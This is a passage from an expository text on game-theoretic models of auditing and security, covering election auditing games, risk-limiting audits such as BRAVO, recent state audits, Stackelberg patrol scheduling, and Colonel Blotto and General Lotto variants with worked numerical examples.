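These payoffs depend on how many votes the hacker gains, not on whether the winner changes. Suppose the hacker's candidate lost 25 states of equal size and needs five of them to win, and the auditor can inspect five. Both sides do best by picking their states at random. If the hacker alters five states, all of them escape inspection 29% of the time, for an average gain of 1.46 states. If the hacker alters four, all of them escape inspection 38% of the time, for an average gain of 1.53. A hacker who wants the highest average gain therefore alters four states, which is one too few to change the winner.

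Behnezhad and colleagues therefore look for a (u, p)-maxmin strategy for the auditor. They fix the number of votes the hacker needs and find the plan that is most likely to stop any attack of that size.

### The most that any auditor can achieve

In an example with four states worth 3, 2, 2 and 1 votes, a hacker needs at least 4 votes, so a set of states is sufficient if it is worth 4 or more. The smallest sufficient sets are the 3-vote state with any other state, and the two 2-vote states together. Larger sets also work, but they only make the hacker easier to catch.

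Behnezhad and colleagues use a linear program to find the limit on the auditor's success. It assigns each sufficient set a nonnegative number so that, for every state, the numbers of the sets containing that state add up to at most 1. The program maximizes the total of all the numbers, and opt is that maximum.

In the example, the program can assign 1 to the set with the 3-vote and 1-vote states, 1 to the pair of 2-vote states, and 0 to every other set. The total is 2, which the next step confirms is the maximum.

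The hacker can divide each of these numbers by opt and use the results as the probabilities of a mixed strategy. In the example, the hacker picks each of the two sets half the time. Because the numbers at any state add up to at most 1, the hacker alters any given state with probability at most 1/opt. An auditor with m inspections therefore catches this hacker with probability at most m/opt, whichever states are inspected. With one inspection, the limit in the example is 1/2, because the two sets have no state in common and a single inspection cannot check both.

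### From the limit to an audit plan

Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, with the same optimal value. Here the dual gives each state a weight of zero or more, so that the weights in every sufficient set add up to at least 1, and makes the total weight as small as possible. The auditor then uses the weights, divided by opt, as the probabilities for drawing a state to inspect:

| State | Weight | Chance of drawing it |
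|---|---|---|
| 3 votes | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 votes | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 votes | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1 vote | 0 | 0 |

These weights add up to 2. The hacker's two sets have no state in common and each needs a weight of at least 1, so no smaller total is possible and opt is 2.

Every sufficient set has a weight of at least 1, so a single draw hits it with probability at least 1/opt. In the example, one inspection catches the hacker at least half the time, which is the best possible guarantee. The auditor can ignore the 1-vote state because the hacker can use it only with the 3-vote state or both 2-vote states.

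Sometimes more than one plan is best. A weight of 1/2 for every state also works, because every sufficient set contains at least two states. The auditor could pick each of the four states with equal probability and do just as well.

For m inspections, Behnezhad and colleagues draw m times from the same probabilities. The chance that every draw misses the hacker is at most (1 − 1/opt)<sup>m</sup>. When m equals opt, that chance is at most 1/e, or about 37%, so the auditor succeeds at least 63% of the time. With fewer inspections, the chance of success is at least 63% of m/opt, because each extra draw helps less than the one before. The method therefore achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the best possible probability.

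That can still be well short of the best plan. In the example, two random draws guarantee only a 3/4 chance of protecting the election. But an auditor who inspects the 3-vote state and one of the 2-vote states always succeeds, because the other two states together have only 3 votes.

The random draws do worse because they pick the same state twice three-eighths of the time. Replacing any repeat with a new draw raises the guarantee to 5/6. An auditor who instead doubles the drawing probabilities and uses them as each state's chance of being in the pair never fails. This auditor always inspects the 3-vote state and tosses a coin to choose between the two 2-vote states.

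A real election could have hundreds of millions of sufficient sets, but the auditor doesn't have to list them. To check the proposed weights, a program only has to find the sufficient set with the lowest total weight. This is a version of the knapsack problem, which a computer can solve quickly when the votes are small whole numbers.

### How far a few audits go

The earlier example of 25 equal states, of which the hacker needs five, has an opt of 5. When the states are equal, the best plan is to inspect different states at random. The table compares it with the upper limit and with draws that can repeat:

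| States inspected | Upper limit (m/opt) | Chance of success if draws can repeat | Best possible chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 60% | 49% | 50% |
| 5 | 100% | 67% | 71% |
| 10 | 100% | 89% | 94% |
| 21 | 100% | 99% | 100% |

The upper limit is of no use with five or more inspections, although the auditor needs 21 to be certain of catching the hacker. The random draws come close to the best plan throughout.

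The number of states the hacker needs matters just as much. Five inspections stop a hacker who needs ten states 94% of the time, but the rate falls to 37% if the hacker needs two states and 20% if one is enough. A few full audits therefore give the least protection in close elections, which are the easiest to steal.

### The auditing game as a Blotto game

Behnezhad and colleagues also show how to turn the auditing game into what they call a Threshold Blotto game, in which each battlefield can have its own contest rule and a player wins the game by reaching a set total.

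The example with four states becomes a game with five battlefields, one for each state and one for reserves. The hacker has eight troops, one for each electoral vote, and the auditor has one troop for each inspection. The hacker alters a state by sending as many troops as it has votes, and the auditor inspects a state by sending one troop. Infinite penalties rule out sending any other number of troops to a state.

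The auditor scores a point in any state where both sides have troops, and one point wins the game. The hacker must keep unused troops in a reserve that holds at most four, so at least four must go to the states. For example, an attack on the 3-vote and 1-vote states leaves exactly four in reserve.

Any method that solved every Threshold Blotto game would therefore solve every auditing game, so Threshold Blotto is at least as hard to solve. The conversion doesn't prove that either game is hard. It also proves nothing about ordinary Blotto games, which lack the rule that lets one of the auditor's troops beat three of the hacker's.

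### What the game leaves out

Behnezhad and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications, including the assumption that both players know the true result in every state. They suggest using polls in place of the true results, but point out that polling errors are sometimes larger than the margin of victory.

An auditor who knew the true results, as assumed here, could compare them with the reported ones and would not need audits. But the same method also works with only the reported results. The auditor then considers the states that the reported winner carried, and a set of them is sufficient if that candidate would lose the election without that set.

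Some states may also be impossible to audit. If the auditor can't inspect the 3-vote state in the example, the hacker can combine it with any of the other three. Opt rises from 2 to 3, so one inspection succeeds only a third of the time and two succeed two thirds of the time. If the state that can't be audited is large enough to change the winner by itself, no number of inspections elsewhere will help.

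This problem has become less serious since 2018, when many states had no equipment or laws that allowed audits. According to MIT Election Lab's *Post-election audits*, all 50 states now compare paper records with machine totals in some way after elections. Louisiana is the only state that still uses electronic voting machines without a paper trail.

Audits also differ in cost, but the game limits only their number. The cost of a full hand count may grow with a state's population. *Protecting Elections by Recounting Ballots* (Elkind, Gan and colleagues, 2019) reports that a statewide recount in Washington cost the Democratic Party $730,000 in 2004, and that the fee for one in Wisconsin was $3.5 million in 2016. With a fixed budget, an auditor might have to choose between auditing one large state and several small ones.

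Finally, a real audit may check only a sample of ballots and miss the fraud. If each inspection of an altered state has a 90% chance of exposing the fraud, the otherwise perfect plan for two inspections lets a hacker who alters the 3-vote and 1-vote states escape 10% of the time.

### When an audit repairs only one state

The rule that the hacker loses everything if caught once also matters a lot. It is reasonable if finding fraud in one state leads officials to check all the others, but the law doesn't always require that. MIT Election Lab notes that Massachusetts lets its secretary of state order more audits if the first raises doubts, while Georgia has no specific legal process for handling discrepancies.

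In Elkind and colleagues' model, a recount restores the true result only in the district recounted. The defender sees the whole attack before choosing where to recount, but can still lose. In one example, the hacker flips two districts worth 49 points each, and the defender can recount only one. The hacker's candidate keeps 49 points, ties with the rightful winner and wins the tie-break. In the auditing game, inspecting either district would have defeated the hacker.

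Simple methods can find the best attack and the best recounts when there are only two candidates, but choosing the recounts is NP-complete with as few as three candidates in a popular vote.

Shah, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Blotto on the Ballot*, studied a similar game in which a party adds fake votes at polling stations. The election commission sends out a limited number of inspectors, and each one cancels the fake votes at a single station. In equilibrium, only the commission randomises, and it inspects a station more often if fake votes are cheap to add there.

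If there are ten identical stations and two inspectors, the party spreads its fake votes evenly and always keeps 80% of them. In the auditing game, a hacker who altered all ten states would certainly lose everything to a single inspection.

### Risk-limiting audits

Many election officials check a sample of ballots from across a whole contest instead of choosing a few states or counties to recount in full. In a risk-limiting audit, they keep sampling until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough or they move to a full hand count. The risk limit is the maximum chance that the audit will confirm the reported winner if that winner is wrong. A 5% limit doesn't mean the reported winner has a 5% chance of being wrong.

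One simple method is called BRAVO. The statistician Philip Stark, who also co-authored the auditing game, developed it with Mark Lindeman and Vincent Yates. Suppose a candidate reportedly won a two-way race by 56% to 44%. The auditors start with a score of 1. They multiply it by 1.12 for each sampled ballot that supports the reported winner and by 0.88 for each that supports the loser. With a 5% risk limit, they stop when the score reaches 20.

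If the reported winner really lost or tied, the score doesn't grow on average. It behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays games that are fair at best. That gambler has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching $20. This limit holds however the hacker spread the changes, as long as the auditors draw the ballots at random after the count.

If the reported result is right, the audit needs about 420 ballots on average when the margin is 12 points. When the margin is 2 points, it needs about 15,000, because a margin six times smaller requires 36 times as many ballots. The size of the electorate makes little difference unless the electorate is very small.

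Some voting systems keep an electronic record of each ballot, which auditors can compare with the paper ballot. Older systems may only report totals for batches of ballots, so auditors count whole batches by hand and compare the totals. Comparing individual ballots usually requires auditors to examine fewer of them.

### A whole country instead of a few states

If every state ran such an audit with a 5% risk limit, a hacker who changed the winner of one state would escape at most 5% of the time. In the example with 25 equal states, the same hacker would escape five full audits 80% of the time. Auditing every state this way can therefore be safer and cheaper than fully auditing a few, at least where the margins are not too small.

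The United States is far from having such a system. The Election Assistance Commission's *Election Audits Across the United States* (2025) notes that the country has no national audit standard. Nobody chooses which states to inspect after a presidential election, as the auditor does in the game. MIT Election Lab counts seven states that require risk-limiting audits and 36 that require traditional ones, which usually check a fixed share of machines, precincts or ballots however close the race is.

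An auditor can also save work by checking only what decides the election. In *Risk-Limiting Audits for Parliamentary Majorities*, Freestone, Leung and Vukcevic (2026) test whether a party really won a majority of seats, not whether every reported result is right. Suppose a party reportedly won five seats and needs three for a majority. It lacks a majority only if at least three of those five results are wrong.

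Each seat has its own score, as in BRAVO, and the auditors multiply the three lowest scores. If the product reaches 20, they can confirm the majority with a 5% risk limit. A score of 2.8 at each of these three seats is enough, whereas checking each seat separately would require a score of 20 at every one.

In simulations that included data from India's 2014 election, this cut the number of ballots by a factor of almost a thousand in some cases. Freestone and colleagues also tried sampling mainly from the seats with the weakest evidence. That can waste effort if the party really lost one of those seats, because the score for that seat will not grow. They therefore added a filter to avoid seats that look lost.

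This is the statistical counterpart of the auditing game's sufficient sets. To apply it to a US presidential election, auditors would have to account for states' different numbers of electoral votes.

### Recent audits in Georgia, Colorado and Texas

Georgia has used risk-limiting audits since 2020. The Current (2026) reported that 20 people each rolled a ten-sided die in public for the state's May 2026 audit. Officials used the 20-digit number to choose which batches of ballots each of the 159 counties would count by hand, so nobody could have known in advance which batches they could tamper with unchecked.

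In November 2025, Georgia's counties checked 355 batches from an election for the Public Service Commission. The Georgia Secretary of State reported in *Raffensperger* (2025) that 351 matched exactly and that the audit confirmed the winner. Colorado, which ran the first statewide risk-limiting audit in 2017, also confirmed its 2025 results, according to the Colorado Department of State's *Statewide Bipartisan Post-Election Audit Complete* (2025).

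The May 2026 audit was Georgia's first to cover two statewide races. After the midterms that November, the state ran a record 20 audits, according to WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026). The local site Focal News reported in *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026) that over a million ballots were counted by hand. A single statewide race with a comfortable margin would need far fewer under ideal sampling, but Georgia checked 20 contests and counted whole batches.

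Texas began its first mandatory statewide audit the same month, under a 2021 law. Radcliffe (2026), in *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*, reported that James Talarico had won the Senate race by 12 percentage points, so a fairly small sample should be enough to confirm the result. If the evidence from the sample is too weak, officials can examine more ballots and may eventually order a full recount.

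The strength of an audit's evidence depends mainly on the number of ballots checked and the margin, not on the fraction of all ballots checked. Some critics wanted a full count from the start. The former CBS correspondent Lara Logan called the audit "worse than useless" because it looks at only a fraction of the votes. The activist Joe Oltmann objected that "a dice roll is not an audit", but the dice prevent anyone from predicting which ballots will be checked.

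Logan and Oltmann also asked for checks on voters' eligibility and on who had handled the ballots. A risk-limiting audit can show that the machines counted the paper ballots correctly, but not that every voter was eligible or that nobody replaced the ballots before the audit.

### Audits with punishment

In the auditing game, a hacker who is caught gets nothing, which is no worse than not attacking. The hacker therefore has no reason to hold back, however likely the auditor is to succeed. In a different group of models, called audit games, the auditor can also set a punishment.

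*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) uses the example of a hospital whose employees might look at patients' records without permission. The hospital can check one of several possible violations. It announces the probability of auditing each one and a punishment x between 0 and 1. The employee then chooses the most profitable violation, or none. Punishment also harms the hospital, for example because fear of it makes staff less productive. The hospital therefore loses a times x, where a is a constant, whether or not it catches anyone.

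Suppose there are four equally tempting records, and looking at one gives the employee a benefit of 0.2 if the hospital doesn't check it and nothing if it does. If the hospital checks one record at random and the punishment for being caught is x, the employee's expected gain is 0.15 − x/4, so a punishment of 0.6 is enough to deter the employee. With two checks, 0.2 is enough.

With 100 records and one check, the punishment would have to be 99 times the employee's benefit, or 19.8. The model's maximum is 1, so the hospital would need more checks.

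Deterrence may also leave the hospital worse off. If the hospital loses 1 from an unchecked violation and nothing from a checked one, then with four records, one check and no punishment, it loses 0.75 on average. It loses 0.6a if it deters the employee, so deterrence is worthwhile only if a is below 1.25.

For any fixed punishment, linear programs give the best audit probabilities. Finding the best punishment is harder, because the hospital's payoff can rise and fall several times as the punishment increases. Blocki and colleagues found an efficient algorithm that comes as close to the best result as the user likes.

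A second paper, *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014), allows several checks at once and limits who can carry out each one. For instance, a manager may be able to audit only the people who report to them. The paper also covers the case where each kind of violation has a different punishment.

These models have only one potential offender at a time. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) extends the approach to many people who respond to the same audit policy. Such a game can have several equilibria, so the auditor chooses a policy based on its result in the worst one.

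## Which modelling assumptions decide the answer?

In Blocki and colleagues' audit game, the hospital announces how often it will check each record, while the auditor in the auditing game announces nothing. The two inspection models make different assumptions about who moves first and who sees what. Schwartz and Teneketzis (2014), in *Games of Strategy*, include the order of moves in a short list of assumptions behind any Blotto result, along with what the players know, whether they can split their resources and what they are trying to achieve. Changing just one of these assumptions can make a good defence useless.

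### What can the attacker see?

Suppose a defender has one guard for two equally valuable sites, and an attacker can attack one of them. An attack always succeeds unless the guard is at that site. If the defender picks the guard's site by a secret coin toss, the attack succeeds half the time, so the guard halves the losses. If the attacker can see where the guard is, it attacks the other site and always succeeds, so the guard prevents no losses, even if a coin toss decided its site.

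Knowing only that the defender tosses a coin doesn't help the attacker, just as knowing the probabilities didn't help against two guards at three sites. The same is true of any maxmin strategy in a zero-sum game, because the defender chose the probabilities to do as well as possible against the most damaging reply. An attacker who learns them can do no more damage than the defender has already allowed for. A leak can do more harm when the probabilities are badly chosen. If the guard is at site 1 on 70% of days, an attacker who finds out can go to site 2 and succeed 70% of the time.

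John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem shows that a defender with good probabilities gains nothing by keeping them secret from a good opponent. The highest payoff that the defender can guarantee is the same whether it or the attacker has to choose probabilities first. Paarporn and Marden compare this value to the worst-case bounds that engineers calculate for control systems.

Several real patrol schedules depend on the difference between knowing the probabilities and knowing the day's posting. An and Tambe, in *Game Theory for Security*, describe systems based on leader-follower (Stackelberg) games. The defender first commits to a mixed strategy. The attacker watches long enough to learn the probabilities, then picks the most rewarding target without knowing where the guards will be that day.

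Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using such a system in August 2007 to decide which roads into the airport get vehicle checkpoints and when dog teams patrol the eight terminals. The US Federal Air Marshals Service began using one for international flights in October 2009, and the Coast Guard began using one for patrols in the port of Boston in April 2011. An and Tambe assume that attackers watch because patrols are visible and people are bad at making unpredictable schedules by hand.

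These games also differ from Blotto games in that the attacker usually strikes one target instead of dividing a budget, and there may be limits on where the defender can send resources. An air marshal, for example, has to land in time to catch the next flight, so the program has to choose whole tours instead of single flights.

A defender sometimes wants the attacker to know its security settings. In *Optimizing Personalized Email Filtering Thresholds to Mitigate Sequential Spear Phishing Attacks*, Zhao, An and Kiekintveld modelled an organisation that sets its email filter separately for each employee. They assume the worst case, that attackers know every setting, because people who write deceptive emails for particular targets research an organisation's security first.

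In the phishing model, an attacker emails an employee only if the expected gain is greater than the cost. Suppose a password is worth $100,000 and each email costs $500. The employee falls for 10% of the emails that get through the filter, and has access to the password with probability 1/2. An email that gets through is worth $5,000 to the attacker on average, so the attacker ignores this employee if the filter lets through fewer than one email in ten.

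Walls and barriers stay in place, so a defender can't hide their location by randomising. *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* (Powell, 2009) studies a defender who divides resources among several sites before an attacker chooses where to strike. This game always has an equilibrium in which neither side randomises and the defender's division makes the attacker's best option as poor as possible.

Suppose three sites are worth 60, 30 and 10 to the attacker, and x units of protection at a site cut the chance of a successful attack to 1/(1 + x). A defender with four units should put three at the first site, one at the second and none at the third. The attacker then expects 15 from either of the first two sites and 10 from the third. If the defender split the units evenly, the attacker would expect about 26 from the first site.

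The defender equalises the attacker's expected gain at the first two sites because the attacker always strikes where that gain is highest. While one site offers the attacker more than any other, the defender can reduce its loss by moving protection there from sites the attacker is ignoring.

### A small hidden reserve

Many defenders have both fixed barriers and mobile patrols. Paarporn and Marden give a formula for a defender who places part of its budget publicly in advance, in proportion to the sites' values, and keeps the rest hidden. The game is a General Lotto game, in which the players' remaining budgets need to hold only on average. The table applies the formula to a defender and an attacker with equal total budgets:

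| Public part of the defender's budget | Share of the total value that the defender keeps |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Half | 46% |
| 80% | 38% |
| 90% | 30% |
| All | 0% |

If the defender's whole allocation is public, the attacker can outbid it at almost every site. Hiding a tenth of the budget prevents this, because the attacker no longer knows how much it must spend to win any site. Here, a wholly public defence would need two units to do as well as one hidden unit. Public barriers can therefore still be the better purchase if they cost less than half as much as hidden patrols.

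### What if the information arrives gradually?

*Blotto Politics* (Washburn, 2013) models US presidential elections in three cases. The party that spends more in a state, after allowing for any head start, wins its electoral votes, and a majority of electoral votes wins the election. In the first case, one party knows the other's spending plan. In the second, both parties spend continuously and gradually reveal their spending. In the third, neither knows anything about the other's spending, as in a Blotto game.

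In the first case, with 51 equal states and no head starts, the party with the known plan would need almost twice its rival's budget to be certain of a majority, because the rival has to outspend it only in the 26 states where that party plans to spend least. With secret plans and equal budgets, neither party has an advantage.

Security problems can resemble any of the three cases. A published plan for new barriers fits the first. The struggle between phishers and takedown companies is closer to the second, since both sides can see sites appear, vanish and come back. A single night of patrols fits the third.

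Seeing earlier results doesn't always change what players should do. Klumpp and Konrad (2018), in *Sequential Majoritarian Blotto Games*, studied players with fixed budgets who fight one battle after another until someone has won a majority. Under many contest rules, each player spends the same amount on every battle they reach. In a best-of-five contest, that is a fifth of the budget, whatever the score. Under the lottery rule, a player with twice the opponent's budget wins each battle with probability 2/3 and the best-of-five 79% of the time.

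A modeller can decide which case applies by comparing how long a posting lasts with how long an attacker needs to notice it and act. For a gang that takes a day to prepare, a guard who moves every hour is effectively hidden, but a fence is not. The modeller can also send people to observe the defences. The evaluation of the Coast Guard's system in Boston, for example, included a team of mock attackers. If such a team can estimate how often boats visit each pier but can't predict tomorrow's visits, a leader-follower game is a good fit.

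### How much does a small advantage matter?

A side with three units against two always wins under the winner-take-all rule but wins 60% of the time under the lottery rule. The choice between these rules often determines whether a fixed allocation can be optimal. Shubik and Weber's exponent m covers both rules and the range between them.

Suppose both sides know that the stronger has three units on a battlefield and the weaker has two. Under winner-take-all, adding slightly more than one unit would take the weaker side from certain defeat to certain victory, so it has a strong reason to move that force from somewhere else. The stronger side also has a reason to remove almost a whole unit, since it would still win without it, so neither side will leave its forces where they are.

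Under the lottery rule, one extra unit raises the weaker side's chance from 40% to 50%, and a second raises it to 57%. Each extra unit adds less than the one before, so both sides can settle on a fixed division, as they do in Shubik and Weber's missile-site model when m is small.

Xu and Lui, in *Multi-dimensional Network Security Game*, argue that winner-take-all may oversimplify the contest in Chia and Chuang's phishing game. In their model, an attacker and a defender compete over targets of different values, such as the banks that phishers imitate. They use two contest rules with diminishing returns. If f is the effectiveness of the attack on a target and g is the effectiveness of the defence, the chance of a breach is f/(f + g) under the proportional rule and f(1 − g) under the product rule. The product rule suits cases where the attack must both fool people and get past the defender's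 checks.

They proved that if returns diminish strictly, each version has exactly one equilibrium, and neither side randomises in it. For example, suppose one target is worth twice as much as another and each unit of defence halves the chance that an attack gets past. A defender with three units should put two at the more valuable target and one at the other. Attacks then get past the defence a quarter of the time at the first target and half the time at the second, so both targets are equally attractive and the attacker divides its resources evenly.

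If unused resources are worthless, the defender gains nothing by keeping this division secret, because an even split is already the attacker's best reply to it. In the game with one guard and two sites, by contrast, hiding the guard prevented half of the losses.

The contest rule also determines whether attackers concentrate on the most valuable targets. Under Xu and Lui's proportional rule, both sides send something to every target and more to the valuable ones. No target stays empty, because even a tiny force is very effective where nobody opposes it. Under the product rule, both sides may ignore the least valuable targets, and the attacker's choice among the defended ones depends on how quickly extra defence loses its effect:

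| Effect of each extra unit of defence | Where the attacker sends more |
|---|---|
| Cuts the remaining chance of a breach by a smaller percentage than the last unit | The more valuable targets |
| Cuts it by the same percentage | The same amount to each |
| Cuts it by a larger percentage | The less valuable targets |

A modeller who finds that attackers avoid the most valuable targets can't conclude that the attackers value targets differently from the defender. They may just be avoiding strong defences.

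Exercises with mock attackers can help identify the contest rule. If three units ever lose to two, strict winner-take-all is wrong. If three units beat two six times in a row, the lottery rule is unlikely, because it would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. But the run wouldn't establish winner-take-all, because with an exponent of 4, three units beat two 84% of the time and win six in a row about a third of the time. Distinguishing a high exponent from strict winner-take-all takes many trials with nearly equal forces.

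### What happens to unused resources?

In the classic Blotto game, unused resources are worthless. This assumption suits guards who are on duty for the night and paid whether or not they have anything to do, but not money that the defender could spend on something else.

*Equilibria of the Colonel Blotto Games with Costs* (Kaźmierowski, 2024) includes the costs of obtaining resources and of sending them to each battlefield. Adding an extra battlefield turns this game into a zero-sum Blotto game. The extra battlefield can serve as a bank account, where a unit earns what it would have cost to use elsewhere.

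A game in which both sides can waste money is equivalent to a zero-sum game if the battlefields themselves are zero-sum. Paying each player an amount equal to the other's costs would make the two payoffs sum to zero. The payment wouldn't change any decision, because players can't influence their opponent's costs.

The third kind of budget, used in General Lotto games, has to hold only on average. Roger Myerson used this simplification in 1993 to make more complicated problems manageable. In equilibrium, the weaker side wins Rw/(2Rs) of the battlefields' total value, where Rw and Rs are the weaker and stronger sides' budgets, however many battlefields there are and whatever each is worth.

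The table compares the three kinds of budget for the earlier example of ten equal sites under the winner-take-all rule:

| Limit on resources | Average share of the sites the defender loses |
|---|---|
| Defender has exactly 8 units, attacker has 1 | 4% |
| Defender has 8 units on average, attacker has 1 | 6.25% |
| No limit, but each unit costs money; each site is worth eight times as much to the defender as to the attacker | 6.25% |

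The last two results are the same because players without a budget limit spend according to what they have to gain or lose. Here the defender spends eight times as much as the attacker on average. Doubling the defender's wealth would change nothing, because the defender already spends as much as it wants to.

Paarporn and Marden consider General Lotto an accurate approximation to the Blotto game with about ten or more battlefields, but its accuracy depends on the budgets being fairly close. In this example, General Lotto overstates the defender's losses by more than half. The two games agree exactly when the number of battlefields is at least twice the ratio of the budgets, which is 16 sites here.

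When resources cost money, a larger budget can hurt the player who gets it. In an example Xu and Lui give under their product rule, the defender has more resources than it wants to use and the attacker has too few. If the attacker obtains more and uses them, the defender responds by using some of its reserves, and the attacker may then make less profit than before.

A modeller can tell which kind of budget applies from what happens to unspent resources. If a security department returns money at the end of the year, its budget isn't what limits its spending, and the model should use the stakes instead. If a gang stays quiet for three weeks and then launches a month's worth of attacks in one night, an averaged budget fits better than a fixed one.

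### One site at a time

An attacker may have the resources to hit several sites but not the people or the planning to do so at once. Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Beyond Arbitrary Allocations*, studied a General Lotto game in which one player can send resources to only a single battlefield, while the other remains free to cover them all. In their example, three battlefields are worth 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 of the total. Calling the restricted player the attacker, the results are:

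| Attacker's budget compared with the defender's | Attacker's average winnings, no restriction | Attacker's average winnings, one site at a time |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 5% | 4–5% |
| Half | 25% | 20% |
| Equal | 50% | 30% |
| Double | 75% | 37.5% |

(The ranges and the figure of 20% come from upper and lower bounds that don't quite meet. From equal budgets upwards, the bounds in the table coincide.)

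The restriction makes little difference to a weak attacker, but it halves the winnings of an attacker with twice the defender's budget. A standard Blotto model therefore greatly overstates the threat from a strong attacker who is restricted in this way.

The attacker's choice of site also depends on its budget. In the strategy that gives the best bound for a weak attacker, the attacker picks the least valuable site 55% of the time and the most valuable one 18% of the time, because the defender gives the least valuable site only a sixth of its budget. An attacker with at least 1.5 times the defender's budget always attacks the most valuable site, and the defender puts its whole budget there.

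Past incidents can show whether a limit on how many places an attacker can strike at once is realistic. If a gang has never struck two places on the same night, despite having the money to do so, a model that lets it strike ten at once is probably wrong.

### When the two sides want different things

In a zero-sum game, the attacker most wants whatever the defender most wants to keep. Suppose instead that a shop has one guard, insured cash at one site and customer records at another. The cash is worth 3 to a thief and the records 1. The shop would lose 1 if the thief took the cash and 3 if the thief took the records.

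If both sides choose in secret, then in equilibrium the shop guards the cash three nights in four, the thief goes for the cash three times in four, and the shop loses 0.75 on average. If the shop instead publicly commits to guarding the cash on 74% of nights, the thief expects 0.78 from the cash and 0.74 from the records. The thief therefore always goes for the cash, and the shop's average loss falls to 0.26.

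The shop can get this result only by committing publicly to its probabilities. Without that commitment, a shop that knew the thief was coming for the cash would be tempted to guard the cash every night, and a thief who expected that would take the records instead. An and Tambe note that a leader can always adjust its probabilities slightly, as the shop does here, to make an indifferent attacker choose the target the leader prefers.

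This also explains why Powell's defender minimises the attacker's best gain even though it cares only about its own losses. The attacker then has several equally good targets and strikes the one where the defender expects to lose least.

The plan depends on knowing what the thief wants. The table shows what happens if the shop is wrong and the thief values the records at 3 and the cash at 1:

| Nights on which the guard is at the cash | Shop's average loss if the thief prefers cash | Shop's average loss if the thief prefers records |
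|---|---|---|
| 74% | 0.26 | 2.22 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The second plan is the shop's maxmin strategy, which would be the right one in a zero-sum game. It limits the loss to 0.75 whatever the thief wants. A defender who is unsure of the attacker's values has to decide whether possibly saving about 0.5 is worth the risk of losing about 1.5 more.

Some models include the defender's uncertainty about the attacker's payoffs. The system at the Los Angeles airport allows for several types of attacker, each with its own payoffs, and the police don't know which type they will face. In *A sequentially variant Blotto game with one-sided and incomplete information*, the defender divides its resources without knowing how much the attacker values each site, and the attacker sees this division before choosing. That game has essentially one equilibrium, unlike the simultaneous games in *Generalizations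 of the General Lotto and Colonel Blotto Games*.

Resale prices, ransom demands and the items that thieves leave behind are evidence of what attackers value. Records of where they attack are harder to interpret, because the choice of target depends on how well it is defended as well as on what it is worth to them.

### Several defenders and one attacker

Most Blotto models have a single defender, but a criminal can choose among many companies. *A Three-Stage Colonel Blotto Game with Applications to Cyber-Physical Security* (Gupta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2014) models two defenders who face the same attacker. The defenders can first pay to add battlefields, and then one can give resources to the other. The attacker sees these choices, divides its forces between the two defenders, and plays a separate Blotto game against each.

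If the attacker has fewer resources than either defender, it attacks only the defender whose sites are worth more per unit of resources. Suppose the first defender has 4.5 units and sites worth 16 in total, the second has 5 units and sites worth 20, and the attacker has 2 units. The second defender's sites are worth 4 per unit, compared with about 3.6 for the first, so the attacker uses both units against the second defender and wins sites worth 4 on average.

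The first defender loses nothing, and could give the second defender up to 0.28 units without becoming the better target. In this example, the poorer defender can therefore help the richer one without harming itself. A defender whom the attacker ignores may also open new sites if they are cheap enough and don't make it too attractive a target.

A strong attacker fights both defenders, and a gift can then benefit the giver as well. Suppose the attacker has 20 units, the defenders have 9 and 1, and each protects many sites worth 100 in total. The attacker sends 15 units against the richer defender and 5 against the poorer one. If the richer defender gives away 0.46 units, the result changes as follows:

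| | Before the gift | After the gift |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's forces against the richer defender | 15 | 14.1 |
| Attacker's forces against the poorer defender | 5 | 5.9 |
| Value the richer defender keeps | 30 | 30.2 |
| Value the poorer defender keeps | 10 | 12.5 |

When the richer defender gives resources to the poorer one, the poorer defender becomes harder to beat, so the attacker moves some of its forces against the poorer defender. The richer defender then gains slightly more from facing a smaller attack than it loses by giving resources away. This happens only when the inequality is large. If the two defenders' sites are equally valuable, the richer one must have at least 5.8 times the other's resources to gain by giving.

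It also requires the attacker to see the gift. An attacker who didn't know about it would leave 15 units against the richer defender, who would then keep only 28.5 instead of 30. The richer defender would therefore give nothing, and the attacker would win 160 instead of 157.3, so being able to see the gift makes the attacker worse off in this example. In *A Three-Stage Colonel Blotto Game*, Gupta, Başar and Schwartz (2014) analysed the version in which the defenders make transfers at the same time as the attacker divides its units. They also found that extra information doesn't necessarily help the player who gets it.

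Defenders can also influence the attacker without cooperating. Paarporn and Marden report that publicly throwing away resources never helps a defender in this kind of game, but publicly giving up something of value can. In the example with the weak attacker, the second defender expects to lose 4 of its 20. If it surrenders 2.3 to the attacker in advance, its remaining sites become slightly less attractive than the first defender's. The attacker then sends everything against the first defender, and the second keeps 17.7 instead of an expected 16.

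As a result, the first defender's average loss rises from zero to about 3.6. A modeller can look for such effects by checking whether attacks on an organisation's neighbours change when it changes its defences. If those attacks rise, all the defenders belong in one game. If they don't change, a separate model for each defender is probably good enough.

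## Do people play as the models predict?

All these models assume that both sides find their best strategies, although mathematicians took 85 years to get from Borel's first game to Roberson's solution for unequal budgets. Economists have tested the assumption by having people, usually students, play Blotto games for small amounts of money. Most players judge correctly whether to concentrate their forces or spread them out. They are worse at varying their choices from round to round, and when they can keep what they don't spend, they tend to spend too much.

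### Do weaker players abandon battlefields?

In *An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games*, Chowdhury, Kovenock and Sheremeta (2011) had 128 undergraduates at Purdue University divide tokens among eight equally valuable boxes. The stronger player in each pair had 200 tokens and the weaker one had 120, and both had to use all their tokens. Each student played 15 rounds under the winner-take-all rule and 15 under the lottery rule.

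Under winner-take-all, Roberson's formulas predict that the weaker player leaves each box empty 40% of the time and otherwise sends any amount up to 50 tokens. The stronger player should send a random amount in the same range to every box. The students broadly did this, and only 0.5% of their allocations were above 50 tokens. But they chose very small and fairly large amounts more often than predicted.

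Their winnings were even closer to the theory:

| Contest rule | Weaker player's predicted share of boxes | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | 30% | 29% |
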